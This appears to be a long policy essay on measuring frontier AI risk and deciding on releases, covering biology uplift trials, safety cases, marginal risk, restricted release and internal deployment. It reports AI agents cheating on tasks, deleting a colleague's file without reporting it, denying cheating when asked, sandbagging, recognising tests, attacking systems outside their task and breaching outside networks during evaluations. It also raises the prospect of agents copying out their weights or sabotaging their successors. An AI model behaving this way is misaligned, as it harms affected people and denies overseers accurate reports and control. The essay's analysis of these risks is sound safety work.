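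For that trial, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with hardly any laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety filters, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions, working without human guidance on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The people assessing the results did not know who had used AI.

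Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The AI group did better on some lesser measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though the difference was just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

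The trial was too small to reliably detect the effect it was designed to measure. The researchers had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI had no effect. The estimate of 1.4 is more informative, and the upper end of its range probably rules out a tripling of a typical novice's chances with AI in 2025.

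The study also shows how poorly question-and-answer tests predict practical help. Models that beat expert virologists on written tests were less useful to the novices than YouTube, which both groups rated above any single model. Two in five people in the AI group never gave a model an image, and those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the AI users lost some confidence in the models, while those without AI became more convinced that it would have helped.

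These results do not translate directly to a real attack. Participants did not have to acquire materials or set up a laboratory, and some tasks were simpler than their real equivalents, so the trial understates the difficulty. But the models tested are now old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think that current models are already dangerous and that safety assessments give false reassurance by relying on "tacit knowledge", the practical skill that people supposedly learn only in the lab. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built a bomb. A single case can't show how often this happens, but it does show a weakness in trials with volunteers, which measure how AI affects the average participant,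 while the danger comes from a few unusually determined people. Nine novices finished the core tasks in eight weeks, five of them without AI, which is a reason to be cautious about assuming that a lack of practical skill will stop people.

### The grey zone

The biological case shows how a company ends up in Karnofsky's "grey zone", where it can't show either that a risk is low or that it is high. Quick tests are reassuring only while models fail them. Once a model passes, showing that it is dangerous requires slower experiments with people, which have so far been inconclusive.

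Trial results also arrive late. Hong and colleagues' participants finished in August 2025, and the paper appeared the following February. By then Anthropic's best model was Claude Opus 4.6, but most of the trial had run on the Claude 4 generation. Anthropic gives this delay as one reason for what it calls the "zone of ambiguity". A bigger trial would give a narrower range, but the model it tested would be even older by the time the results were in.

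How a company spends its testing budget can widen the zone. Since launching Opus 4, Anthropic has required the extra protections for every model with similar or greater general abilities, and it reserves the expensive planning trial for weaker models that might not need them. This is a sensible way to decide which models get which protections, but the table's planning score for its strongest models therefore comes from Opus 4. Nobody ran that trial on Opus 4.6, so it is hard to say how much the risk had grown since Opus 4.

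Evidence about likelihood can come from outside the laboratory. In September 2026 Anthropic published an account of how people had misused its models, including possible work on biological weapons. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who had reviewed it beforehand, called the findings "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. This makes it harder to dismiss the threat as hypothetical, but it does not settle the question about novices, since a state programme already has people with laboratory experience.

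The zone where the evidence is inconclusive is probably a lasting feature of this risk. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky expects to be in it for a long time. His employer would lose a great deal if it had to stop there, but the argument rests on the tests, which are easy to run on one side of the zone and slow on the other. A standard for this kind of risk therefore has to specify what a developer must do in the zone, which is partly a decision about how much risk is acceptable.

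### Comparing one model with another

Risk measurements are more reliable when they are used to compare models. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan ran 20 models through the same 25 scenarios and kept the test items private so that developers could not train on them.

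Cheating here means fooling the scoring system, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, so the rate doesn't depend only on which company made the model.

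These figures are useful even without a theory of catastrophe. A hospital choosing an agent to manage its files would want to know them, and a developer whose model cheats in most runs has a specific problem to fix. The figures also come from outside the companies. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reported that most public safety data comes from developers' own evaluations. But a cheating rate does not measure the chance of a disaster. Deleting a colleague's file is much less serious than taking over a data centre, and a model that rarely cheats might still do so when it matters most.

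### Abilities that a test misses

All these results depend on the tester having seen what the model can do. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that outside auditors are at a disadvantage because the developer knows its model better and has many versions and features that are hard to share all at once.

In Anthropic's table, the older and generally weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than Opus 4.6 on a long virology task. This may be chance, or the testers may have got less out of the stronger model. Either way, one score for one model is too unreliable to base a decision on, and it is safer to report the best result from the whole group. Anthropic also removes some dangerous material from its training data, but considers it plausible that a sophisticated thief who stole the model could largely undo this with further training. Testing the model as sold would not show what it could do after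 that training.

Better testing can reduce these errors. Models that recognise a test are a harder problem, because their dangerous capabilities could escape detection before release, as Bengio and colleagues warned. By 2024, researchers had shown that language models can deliberately do worse on questions about dangerous knowledge, which testers call sandbagging. Testers cannot tell from a low score alone whether a model is sandbagging or lacks the ability.

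AISI found a related problem in July 2026. All five frontier models it tested from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated on computer security tasks, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), an account in the Chinese technology press, gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which cheated in 67 of 475 runs. Some models looked up answers online, and others attacked systems that were not part of the task. One kept working on a task that a configuration error had made impossible, until its attempts to reach the internet set off a security alert.

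Cheating of this kind usually makes a model look more capable than it is, the opposite of sandbagging, but in both cases the score no longer measures the intended skill. Most of the models did not admit to cheating when the researchers asked, and reading their written reasoning did not catch every case. AISI stresses that this need not involve an intention to deceive in the human sense. It checks its published results by hand, which makes them easier to trust, but this will get harder as models work for longer and produce more to read.

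### Would the danger show first?

In 2023, Wiblin raised with Karnofsky the obvious objection that tests will catch stupid models that naively follow instructions, while a cunning model that intends to turn on its developers will recognize the tests and pass them. Developers would then select the models best at passing and feel safer as a result.

Karnofsky replied that testers would probably see a frightening ability, in biology for instance, in a model that could not yet hide it, because a model can be dangerous in other ways without being a reliable deceiver. He hoped that at that point "the burden of proof flips" and developers would have to find out whether their models could fake a test. He suggested testing a series of gradually larger models and looking for a kink in the results, on the theory that a model would struggle to fake a perfectly smooth progression. He also suggested giving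 a model what looks like a real chance to seize control of a sealed-off virtual environment, and examining the model's internal workings directly.

Events have followed roughly the order he guessed. By 2025 companies could see enough biological ability in their models to add protections, and by December 2026 nobody needed subtle methods to see that models could break into a well-defended network. Meanwhile, models that cheated did so clumsily enough for AISI to count the cases. This evidence is unavoidably limited, because testers can count only the concealment they detect. But if models had been reliably hiding dangerous abilities since 2023, the clear results in computer security would be hard to explain.

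He also expected a moment when people could say "this thing is scary as heck", but for biological weapons that moment did not come, and the results fell into the grey zone instead. Anthropic shifted the burden of proof for its own models when it added protections without evidence that they were necessary, but governments mostly left the burden where it was.

The kink test also looks weaker than it did, because real progress is uneven. One generation of models failed all of AISI's network tests and a later one passed them all, yet no one suspected the earlier models of failing on purpose. A sudden improvement can mean that a model has learned a skill, that testers have learned to bring it out, or that the model has stopped hiding it, and testers cannot tell which from the curve alone.

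The reply held for a while, but it may not hold much longer. In February 2026 Anthropic did not believe that its best model was deceptive enough to invalidate the company's evidence. Later that year, according to The Next Web, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low. Testers can still learn a good deal from capability scores, but they can no longer trust a low score merely because the model seems too simple to fake one.

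### Is the science too young for a standard?

Karnofsky's 2024 essay rejects two opposite conclusions that people have drawn from the weakness of these methods. Some want developers to stop until they can measure risk properly, and others want governments to leave developers alone until then. Karnofsky argues that proper measurement could take decades, as it did in other industries, and neither pausing development nor leaving it unregulated for that long seemed realistic or appealing to him.

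He proposed that companies develop risk management as they develop products, by publishing a rough commitment, trying to keep it, noticing what goes wrong and revising it. He acknowledged that the results would not be rigorous, but argued that the realistic alternative to a vague commitment was usually no commitment, and that trying imperfect methods might be the fastest way to gather the data that better ones need. He thought critics would do more good by asking how often a company revises its policy, and whether it lists and eventually answers its open questions, than by complaining about a lack of rigour. By his own account, few companies had published any updates at the time.

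Governments cannot revise their rules so easily, because every amendment is a new political fight. He suggested that they pass laws that require broad features, such as outside audits, and leave the details to companies. He also suggested public institutes with the money to hire experts but limited powers, and guidance for courts on handling cases of harm.

The record since then is decent evidence for the method. Anthropic's early thresholds were badly placed, but the company discovered the grey zone by trying to apply them. This weakens the argument that the science must mature first, because much of what people now know about measuring these risks comes from trying to measure them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading companies had published and updated fuller frameworks by July 2026, as legal deadlines approached. It also found that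 these frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority over decisions. Some of these gaps can be fixed without better science, since a company can already decide who has the power to stop a release.

The objection that risk measurement is immature carries much more weight against a rule that would require developers to prove that the risk is below an exact figure. Nobody can do that for biological weapons today, so developers would have to invent the figure. The objection has little force against a rule that requires developers to run the best available tests, publish the results with margins of error and let outsiders check the reasoning.

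Karnofsky's essay also leaves a tension unresolved. He wants people to prepare for AI in advance because trial and error may be too slow for it, but he recommends trial and error for the preparations. This is consistent as long as mistakes in risk management are less harmful than mistakes in releasing models. Often they are, since a badly chosen threshold can do nothing worse than waste a year of a company's time. But a mistake in risk management can also let a dangerous model out. Anthropic's filters were off for its contractors for eleven months before the company closed the gap. How much harm that could have caused depends on how dangerous the model behind the filters was, which nobody had managed to measure.

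## What makes a release decision an informed one

A developer can run every test in its policy and still not make an informed decision. Suppose a company announces a launch date and promises the model to its customers before the safety team hands in its report. If no result would have made anyone postpone the launch, the report had no bearing on the release, though outside researchers may still find it useful.

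An informed release decision must meet three conditions. The tests could realistically have produced a result that would have changed the decision. Before the results came in, someone settled how much risk was acceptable. A named person made the decision and is accountable for it.

A vague policy makes it hard for a test result to change a release decision, because no result can contradict it. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Google DeepMind promised in version 3.0 of its safety framework to assess risk "holistically" and to balance safety with innovation, but gave no method for doing either.

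The acceptable level of risk has to be set before the risk is measured because companies have strong incentives to call a risk acceptable once they know it, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). A change to Anthropic's own policy shows the difficulty. In May 2025, the month it first switched on its stricter tier of safeguards, the company widened the list of thieves whom that tier's security did not have to stop. The old list explicitly named only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new one covered all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic called the revision minor, and it may have been sensible, since insiders are very hard to stop. But when a company changes a limit in the same month that it first has to meet it, outsiders can't tell whether the change was a correction or an excuse.

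Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is clearer about who is responsible for a decision. It gives the final say to the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer, though both work for the company that wants to sell the model. The company must also publish its reasons for thinking that the benefits justify the risks.

### A worked example

A made-up example makes it easier to see when a test is worth running. Suppose a developer doesn't know whether a model is safe or dangerous, and the chance that it is dangerous is p. Releasing a safe model gains B, releasing a dangerous one loses L, and holding the model back gains nothing. A test catches a dangerous model with chance s, raises a false alarm about a safe one with chance f, and costs d. The developer holds back any model that fails.

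On average, releasing without a test is worth

(1 − p)·B − p·L

and releasing only after a pass is worth

(1 − p)·(1 − f)·B − p·(1 − s)·L − d.

Testing therefore beats untested release when

p·s·L > (1 − p)·f·B + d.

The left side is the harm the test prevents. The right side is the value of the safe models the developer wrongly holds back, plus the cost of the test. The table uses p = 0.02, B = 100, f = 0.1 and d = 3.

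| Loss from a dangerous release (L) | Chance that the test catches it (s) | Untested release | Tested release | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 78 | 79.2 | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 78 | 75.2 | Release untested |
| 10,000 | 0.7 | −102 | 25.2 | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | −102 | −14.8 | Hold back |

With a loss of 1,000, the better test is barely worth running, and the weaker one, which misses half of all dangerous models, isn't worth running at all. With a loss of 10,000, a cautious developer without a test would not release the model. A pass on the better test would let the developer release it with a net gain, but a pass on the weaker test would not.

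Seven out of eight alarms in this example are false, because safe models are so much more common than dangerous ones. If the loss is 1,000, the developer should still withhold the model after an alarm, since releasing it would lose 37.5 on average. If the loss were only 500, releasing it after an alarm would gain 25 on average. The test would then be worthless even if it were free, because the developer would release the model whatever the result.

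The figures also have to include everyone's losses. Suppose the developer keeps the whole gain but would bear only a twentieth of the 1,000 loss. For the developer, the better test prevents an average loss of 0.7 and costs 12.8, so a company that considers only its own interests will skip a test that is worthwhile for society.

### If nobody knows the numbers

One objection is that nobody knows p or L for a frontier model. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor reject probability estimates for AI catastrophes.

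But a developer can choose without exact values. If L is 1,000, the better test is the best option for any p between about 1.8% and 22%. If L is 10,000, the range is about 0.2% to 2.8%. Two experts whose estimates of p differ by a factor of ten can therefore both favour testing. A developer that refuses to estimate p and releases a model untested is still acting as if p were below the bottom of the range.

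This reply has limits. Forecasts of AI catastrophe differ by much more than a factor of ten, and people who also disagree about L will agree on testing only where their ranges overlap, which here is between 1.8% and 2.8%. The quality of the test is also uncertain, because nobody knows s for a model that can recognise when it is being tested. Anyone who treats L as practically infinite, because it includes human extinction, will conclude that no developer should ever release anything.

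Researchers can estimate some of the numbers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models from historical frequencies, incident reports and expert judgement, then estimates how much the models add. Ziosi and colleagues describe a similar approach that researchers have applied to nine cybersecurity risk models. It works much better for computer crime, which has a long record, than for loss of control over AI, which has none.

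Ziosi and colleagues mention robust decision making for cases without a record. Planners use it for climate and disaster risks, testing each option against many possible futures and checking how well it does by several measures. How well the method suits frontier AI is largely untested, but it seems more honest than inventing a single value for p.

### Who has to prove what

When tests show neither that a model is safe nor that it is dangerous, whether the developer may release it depends on who has the burden of proof. The developer may release it if a regulator has to show that it is dangerous, but not if the developer has to show that it is safe.

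Putting the burden of proof on the developer amounts to making the test harder to pass. Suppose a stricter pass mark catches 90% of dangerous models instead of 70%, but also holds back 30% of safe ones instead of 10%. When the loss is 10,000, the stricter mark raises the value of tested release from 25.2 to 45.6. When the loss is 1,000, tested release under the stricter mark is worth only 63.6, less than releasing the model untested. A heavy burden of proof therefore makes sense for the worst dangers but is wasteful for moderate ones, so a standard that treats every risk alike will be too strict about some or too lax about others.

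The burden also can't be absolute, because a rule that demanded certainty would ban every capable model. In his essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky expected that it would probably never be possible to completely rule out a dangerous capability in a model.

Anthropic has taken on part of the burden of proof. Its policy required a written case about the risks of misaligned models only once a model passed a certain level of skill at AI research. In February 2026 the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not passed that level, but admitted that this possibility was "increasingly difficult" to rule out with confidence. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway.

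Somebody still has to judge whether the developer has met its burden. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that Anthropic has basically given up on hard barriers to release and will rely on "reasonable-to-us arguments" that the benefits exceed the risks. Anthropic's own policy recommends that developers make "a strong argument" for safety, but it concedes that one company's idea of a good argument may be very different from another's and concludes that third parties should ideally decide which arguments are adequate.

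### Limits on capability and limits on risk

Older industries put numbers on acceptable risk, and Koessler and colleagues give several examples. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely must have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators call a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million. When a risk falls between two such limits, many industries require operators to keep reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. Engineers call this rule ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable".

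These limits are partly political choices. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and the country. Britain's rules for transporting dangerous substances are at the lenient end, and Switzerland's rules for fixed installations and tunnels are at the strict end.

AI companies mostly set limits on capability rather than risk. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky gives the example of a model that could give a malicious person with a college education a better than 10% chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon, given perhaps $50,000 and six months. A developer can test for something close to that. But capability is only one part of risk, so such a limit can be too strict or too loose without anyone noticing.

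Koessler and colleagues propose that a regulator or company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities would exceed it, and base release decisions mainly on those capabilities. They think risk estimates are still too unreliable to decide a release by themselves. Companies facing a numerical limit are also tempted to produce low estimates. One remedy is to have one assessor judge how much a model helps an attacker acquire a pathogen and another judge how much it helps the attacker release it, so that nobody can steer the total. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to choose the acceptable level of risk, since the public bears it. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) similarly proposes categories of expected harm, with the response to each fixed in advance.

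### Dangerous compared with what?

Absolute risk is all the risk that remains with a model in use, while marginal risk is only the risk the model adds to some baseline. For dangers that existed before AI, such as computer crime, marginal risk is usually more informative and easier to measure. But it depends heavily on whether a developer compares its model with the world before modern AI or with the most dangerous model already available.

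In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI, for example, may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It promises to relax them only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, to keep them more protective than the rival's, and to announce the change.

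The reasoning is plausible for a single release, since one company's strict filters protect hardly anyone if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere. But the company has to know how capable the rival's model is and how good its safeguards are, and it can't easily find out either from outside. Some harms, such as bad medical advice, also grow with the number of users, so a second careless company adds to them. Williams and colleagues doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

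The baseline moves over many releases. Suppose a rule allows each new model to be 10% riskier than the riskiest one on the market. If every model uses the full allowance, they all pass, and after twenty releases the risk is almost seven times what it was. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this pattern, in which each model looks safe enough while the total risk becomes unacceptable. European transport regulators avoid it by requiring a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art, so the baseline cannot get worse.

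Marginal figures can also make a shared danger look small. The post *marginal risk is bs*, on the forum LessWrong, attacks the concept for justifying unacceptable risks. If three developers each had an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster, the total risk would be 99.2%. If one stopped, the total would fall only to 96%, so each could truthfully report a marginal risk of about three percentage points.

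Anthropic argues that stopping alone could make matters worse, because the least careful developers would then set the pace. Under its earlier policy, it promised to keep the absolute risk from its models acceptable whatever its rivals did, but since February 2026 it has made no such unconditional promise. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must explicitly approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to say so when it thinks a model poses a significant absolute risk. These rules make the company's reasoning visible, but they don't set a maximum acceptable level of absolute risk.

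The problem is worse for open weights, because the developer can't undo the release if the comparison turns out to be wrong. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects the practice of justifying each open release by comparing it with the last. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) considers marginal risk more useful, but points out that a comparison on the day of release doesn't show how much harm will follow, since other people can retrain the model. A standard could reduce the danger by requiring developers to report against a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, alongside any comparison with rivals.

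### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, trace the idea to industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport. Companies in these industries used to show that they had followed specific design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that following the rules did not require anyone to consider the safety of the whole system. Nuclear power and aviation now use safety cases too.

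The developer writes the case, a reviewer looks for holes in it, and someone then decides whether to go ahead. The reviewer starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe. A case has four parts, which Buhl and colleagues illustrate with an imaginary chatbot:

- The scope states who can use the model and with which safeguards. It also says when the case expires, for instance after a certain amount of further training.
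- The objective is to keep the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million per year.
- The argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause such an event, even if it tries.
- The evidence includes test results, reports from outside attackers and a forecast of how much users might improve the model.

The developer has to explain why passing the tests means that the model is safe, not just list the tests it completed. A reviewer can help by checking this explanation, because a gap in an argument is easier to spot than a test that nobody thought of running.

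It is becoming harder to argue that the most capable models are safe because they lack the ability to do serious harm. If a model can break into company networks, its developer has to argue instead that its safeguards will hold or that the model won't misuse its abilities, and nobody yet knows how to establish the second claim reliably.

Critics say safety cases give false assurance because a good one is very hard to write and hard to review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. Ziosi and colleagues add that the method was meant for mature technology and loses value when the risks are numerous or poorly understood. A safety case also can't rule out a danger its writers never imagined. These are good reasons not to treat a safety case as proof, but weaker reasons for going without one, because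 a developer that releases a model is relying on some argument for its safety anyway, and reviewers can only criticise an argument that someone has written down.

### Release by degrees

Besides releasing a model to everyone or holding it back, a developer can release it only to selected users. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), it instead gave the model to a group that included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

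Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos to security researchers because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. The same skill would help an attacker, so it mattered who got the model first. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, supported the restriction in his post *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

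Restricted release lets the developer keep some of the benefit when a test raises an alarm. After the alarm in the worked example, the chance of danger is 12.5%. If the loss is 10,000, full release would do far more harm than good on average. Suppose that giving the model only to vetted users keeps 30% of the benefit and exposes the world to 1% of the loss. Restricted release is then worth 13.75 on average, which is better than holding the model back.

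By June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which first had to meet its security requirements. Anthropic said general release would need much stronger safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. It expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, so the restriction could give defenders more time but not permanent protection. Verifying and repairing flaws fast enough had also become harder for the partners than finding them.

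Later releases divided access more finely. By September Anthropic offered one model in two forms, according to mythos.one's user guide *How to Use Claude Mythos*. The public version, Claude Fable 5.1, declines high-risk requests about computer security and the life sciences or passes them to other models, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards for vetted organisations. In October Anthropic introduced three tiers of access for security professionals.

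Glasswing meets two of the three conditions for an informed decision fairly well. Anthropic changed the release because of what it learned about the model, and it publicly took responsibility for the choice. But it doesn't seem to have set the limit beforehand. Even the July 2026 version of its policy lists capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. Anthropic's most conspicuous decision to hold a model back was discretionary, and the company could just as easily have decided to sell the model.

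## Whether release is the right moment to measure

An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had been available inside Anthropic for six weeks when the company announced Project Glasswing. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) dates the start of internal use to 24 February. The announcement settled who outside Anthropic could use the model. A rule that applies only to release would not have covered the separate, earlier decision to let people inside the company use it.

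### The crash-test model

*Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, objects to a pattern common to many proposals for AI rules, in which the developer builds a product, evaluates it, and then either releases it or sends it back for more work. This suits cars, because a faulty brake line doesn't threaten the public until the car is on a public road. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) makes the same objection, using crash tests, choking tests for toys and clinical trials as examples. Those tests mainly protect the product's users, but an AI model could harm people who have never used it, before the developer has sold it to anyone.

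One risk before release is that someone steals the weights. METR points out that training is harder to undo than release in this respect. A developer can take a model off sale or stop its own staff from using it, but the weights can still be stolen. The think tank IAPS, in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, judges the industry's current security probably insufficient against sophisticated attackers such as foreign states. But theft is a weaker reason to measure risk earlier than release than it seems, because Delaney and colleagues think an unreleased model is probably no easier to steal than a released one, and may be harder. The remedy is to secure the weights from the day they exist, and testing can't replace that.

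Employees could also misuse a model. Some have access to versions without the usual refusals and filters, because developers need such versions for testing. Anthropic used such a version of Mythos Preview in a trial of how much the model helps people with virology. Many people can have internal access, and roughly 50,000 contractors had access to Anthropic's models without its bioweapon filters.

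Finally, an AI agent could pursue aims that nobody gave it. Inside the company, it may be able to reach the code, the training systems and the safety tests, so it could copy its own weights out or tamper with its successor's training. Sabotage of a successor is still a forecast, but models have already harmed outsiders before release. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) reported that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were pre-release. Even a strict test at release would have come too late to prevent the break-in. The case gives less support to METR's remedy of testing earlier, since OpenAI was already testing the models when they broke in.

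Korzekwa also makes the familiar argument that behaviour in tests is a poor guide to behaviour afterwards. One of the examples predates today's language models. Charles Ofria, a researcher evolving simulated organisms, wanted to remove every mutant that copied itself faster than its parent, so he measured each mutant in an isolated test environment. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop copying themselves during it. This is a reason to distrust tests at any stage, and testing earlier helps only if a smaller or half-trained model is worse at detecting the test.

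Both critics object to relying only on testing before release, but neither wants to abolish it. METR calls such testing probably necessary, and Korzekwa thinks rules modelled on product safety could be part of a good system.

### How long models stay inside

Delaney and colleagues think the period of internal use before launch has shortened. They report that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it. Their figure for GPT-5 is three weeks, but that is how long outside testers had the model, and OpenAI's staff may have had it for longer. These two figures and the six weeks for Mythos Preview measure slightly different things, so they are weak evidence of a trend.

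How heavily a developer uses the model internally probably matters more than for how long. Six weeks of use by a few testers is very different from six weeks of agents rewriting the company's code, and outsiders can seldom tell which is happening. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) reports that developers increasingly rely on highly capable models for engineering and AI research, while policymakers lack the information to measure the risks. Part of the reason is that nobody outside the company can report problems. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that companies often respond when problems with a public product become visible, but internal use doesn't produce these public signals.

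Delaney and colleagues expect that companies may become reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because their competitors would benefit. A rule that applied only at release would miss any model that was never released, and it would give developers one more reason to withhold their models.

### Five points at which to test

| When the developer tests | What it can learn | What it can still prevent | Main cost |
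|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | A forecast, based on smaller models | Everything, including theft, by not building the model | Wrong forecasts, which may delay a harmless model |
| During training | What unfinished versions can do, and how they misbehave | Further growth in a dangerous ability | Repeated tests and interruptions to an expensive run |
| Before internal use | What the model can do with the company's own tools and permissions | Misuse by staff and harm by internal agents | Engineers wait for a model they want to use |
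| Before release | Whether the finished safeguards withstand attack | Misuse by customers, and publication of weights that nobody can recall | Lost sales |
| After release | What people actually do with the model | Repetition of a harm, if the developer can still change or withdraw the model | Permanent staff and systems for monitoring |

In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues proposed testing models at several points. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that companies' policies typically schedule evaluations during training, before deployment and after it. Coverage of internal use is less consistent. The risk process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to released models, and to internal ones only "in some cases", which concern models getting around oversight.

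METR wants developers to forecast what their next model will be able to do, and not to build one that their precautions can't handle. Since capabilities are hard to predict, a forecast is a poor basis for cancelling a training run, but a better one for deciding what security must be ready when the run ends.

Testing during training has gained support since the breaches of summer 2026. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and the developer's system rewards success, so an agent may already be acting on real computers. OpenAI would like the documentation to amount to a full safety case, but it calls this an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of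 aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

AISI reached a similar view two weeks later, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). It wrote that risks are "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself", and that progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing them. AISI wants to develop new technical practices and controls with the companies, and these could later inform formal technical standards. The British government says it wants developers to build the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency. But AISI is "not seeking to mandate requirements", so a developer that disagrees does not have to change its practices.

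In August, AISI reported that agents with internet access had taken sustained action against real people while it was testing their hacking skills. It paused its highest-risk tests of this kind. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it could resume most of its evaluations by 1 October, after restricting internet access, setting up monitoring of tests as they run, and reassessing how it designs them. Anyone who proposes more tests at earlier stages should account for the risk of such incidents and the work needed to prevent them. An early test of a dangerous ability may also run before the developer has finished the safeguards.

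The most useful gate to add is probably a test for dangerous capabilities before a developer's staff start using a model widely, which METR treats as a minimum. The model already exists by then, and the developer will need many of the same tests for release anyway, so the gate mainly adds some delay, plus repeat tests if the model changes.

The results need a different reading, however, because filters designed for customers may not be running. Delaney and colleagues organise the question as a detective might, by means, motive and opportunity, and apply it separately to AI agents and to employees:

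- For an agent, the means are its skills, such as programming and reasoning covertly. Evidence of motive comes from "honeypot" tests, which give the model what looks like a chance to misbehave. Opportunity depends on its permissions and on who is watching.
- For an employee, the means are whatever the model adds to what public models already offer. Staff vetting and records of security violations bear on motive, and limits on access reduce opportunity.

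Under this scheme, harm requires all three, so a developer that can't rule out a motive can still prevent harm by removing the opportunity. This is harder after release, when the developer has much less control over what users connect the model to.

### Harms that appear only in use

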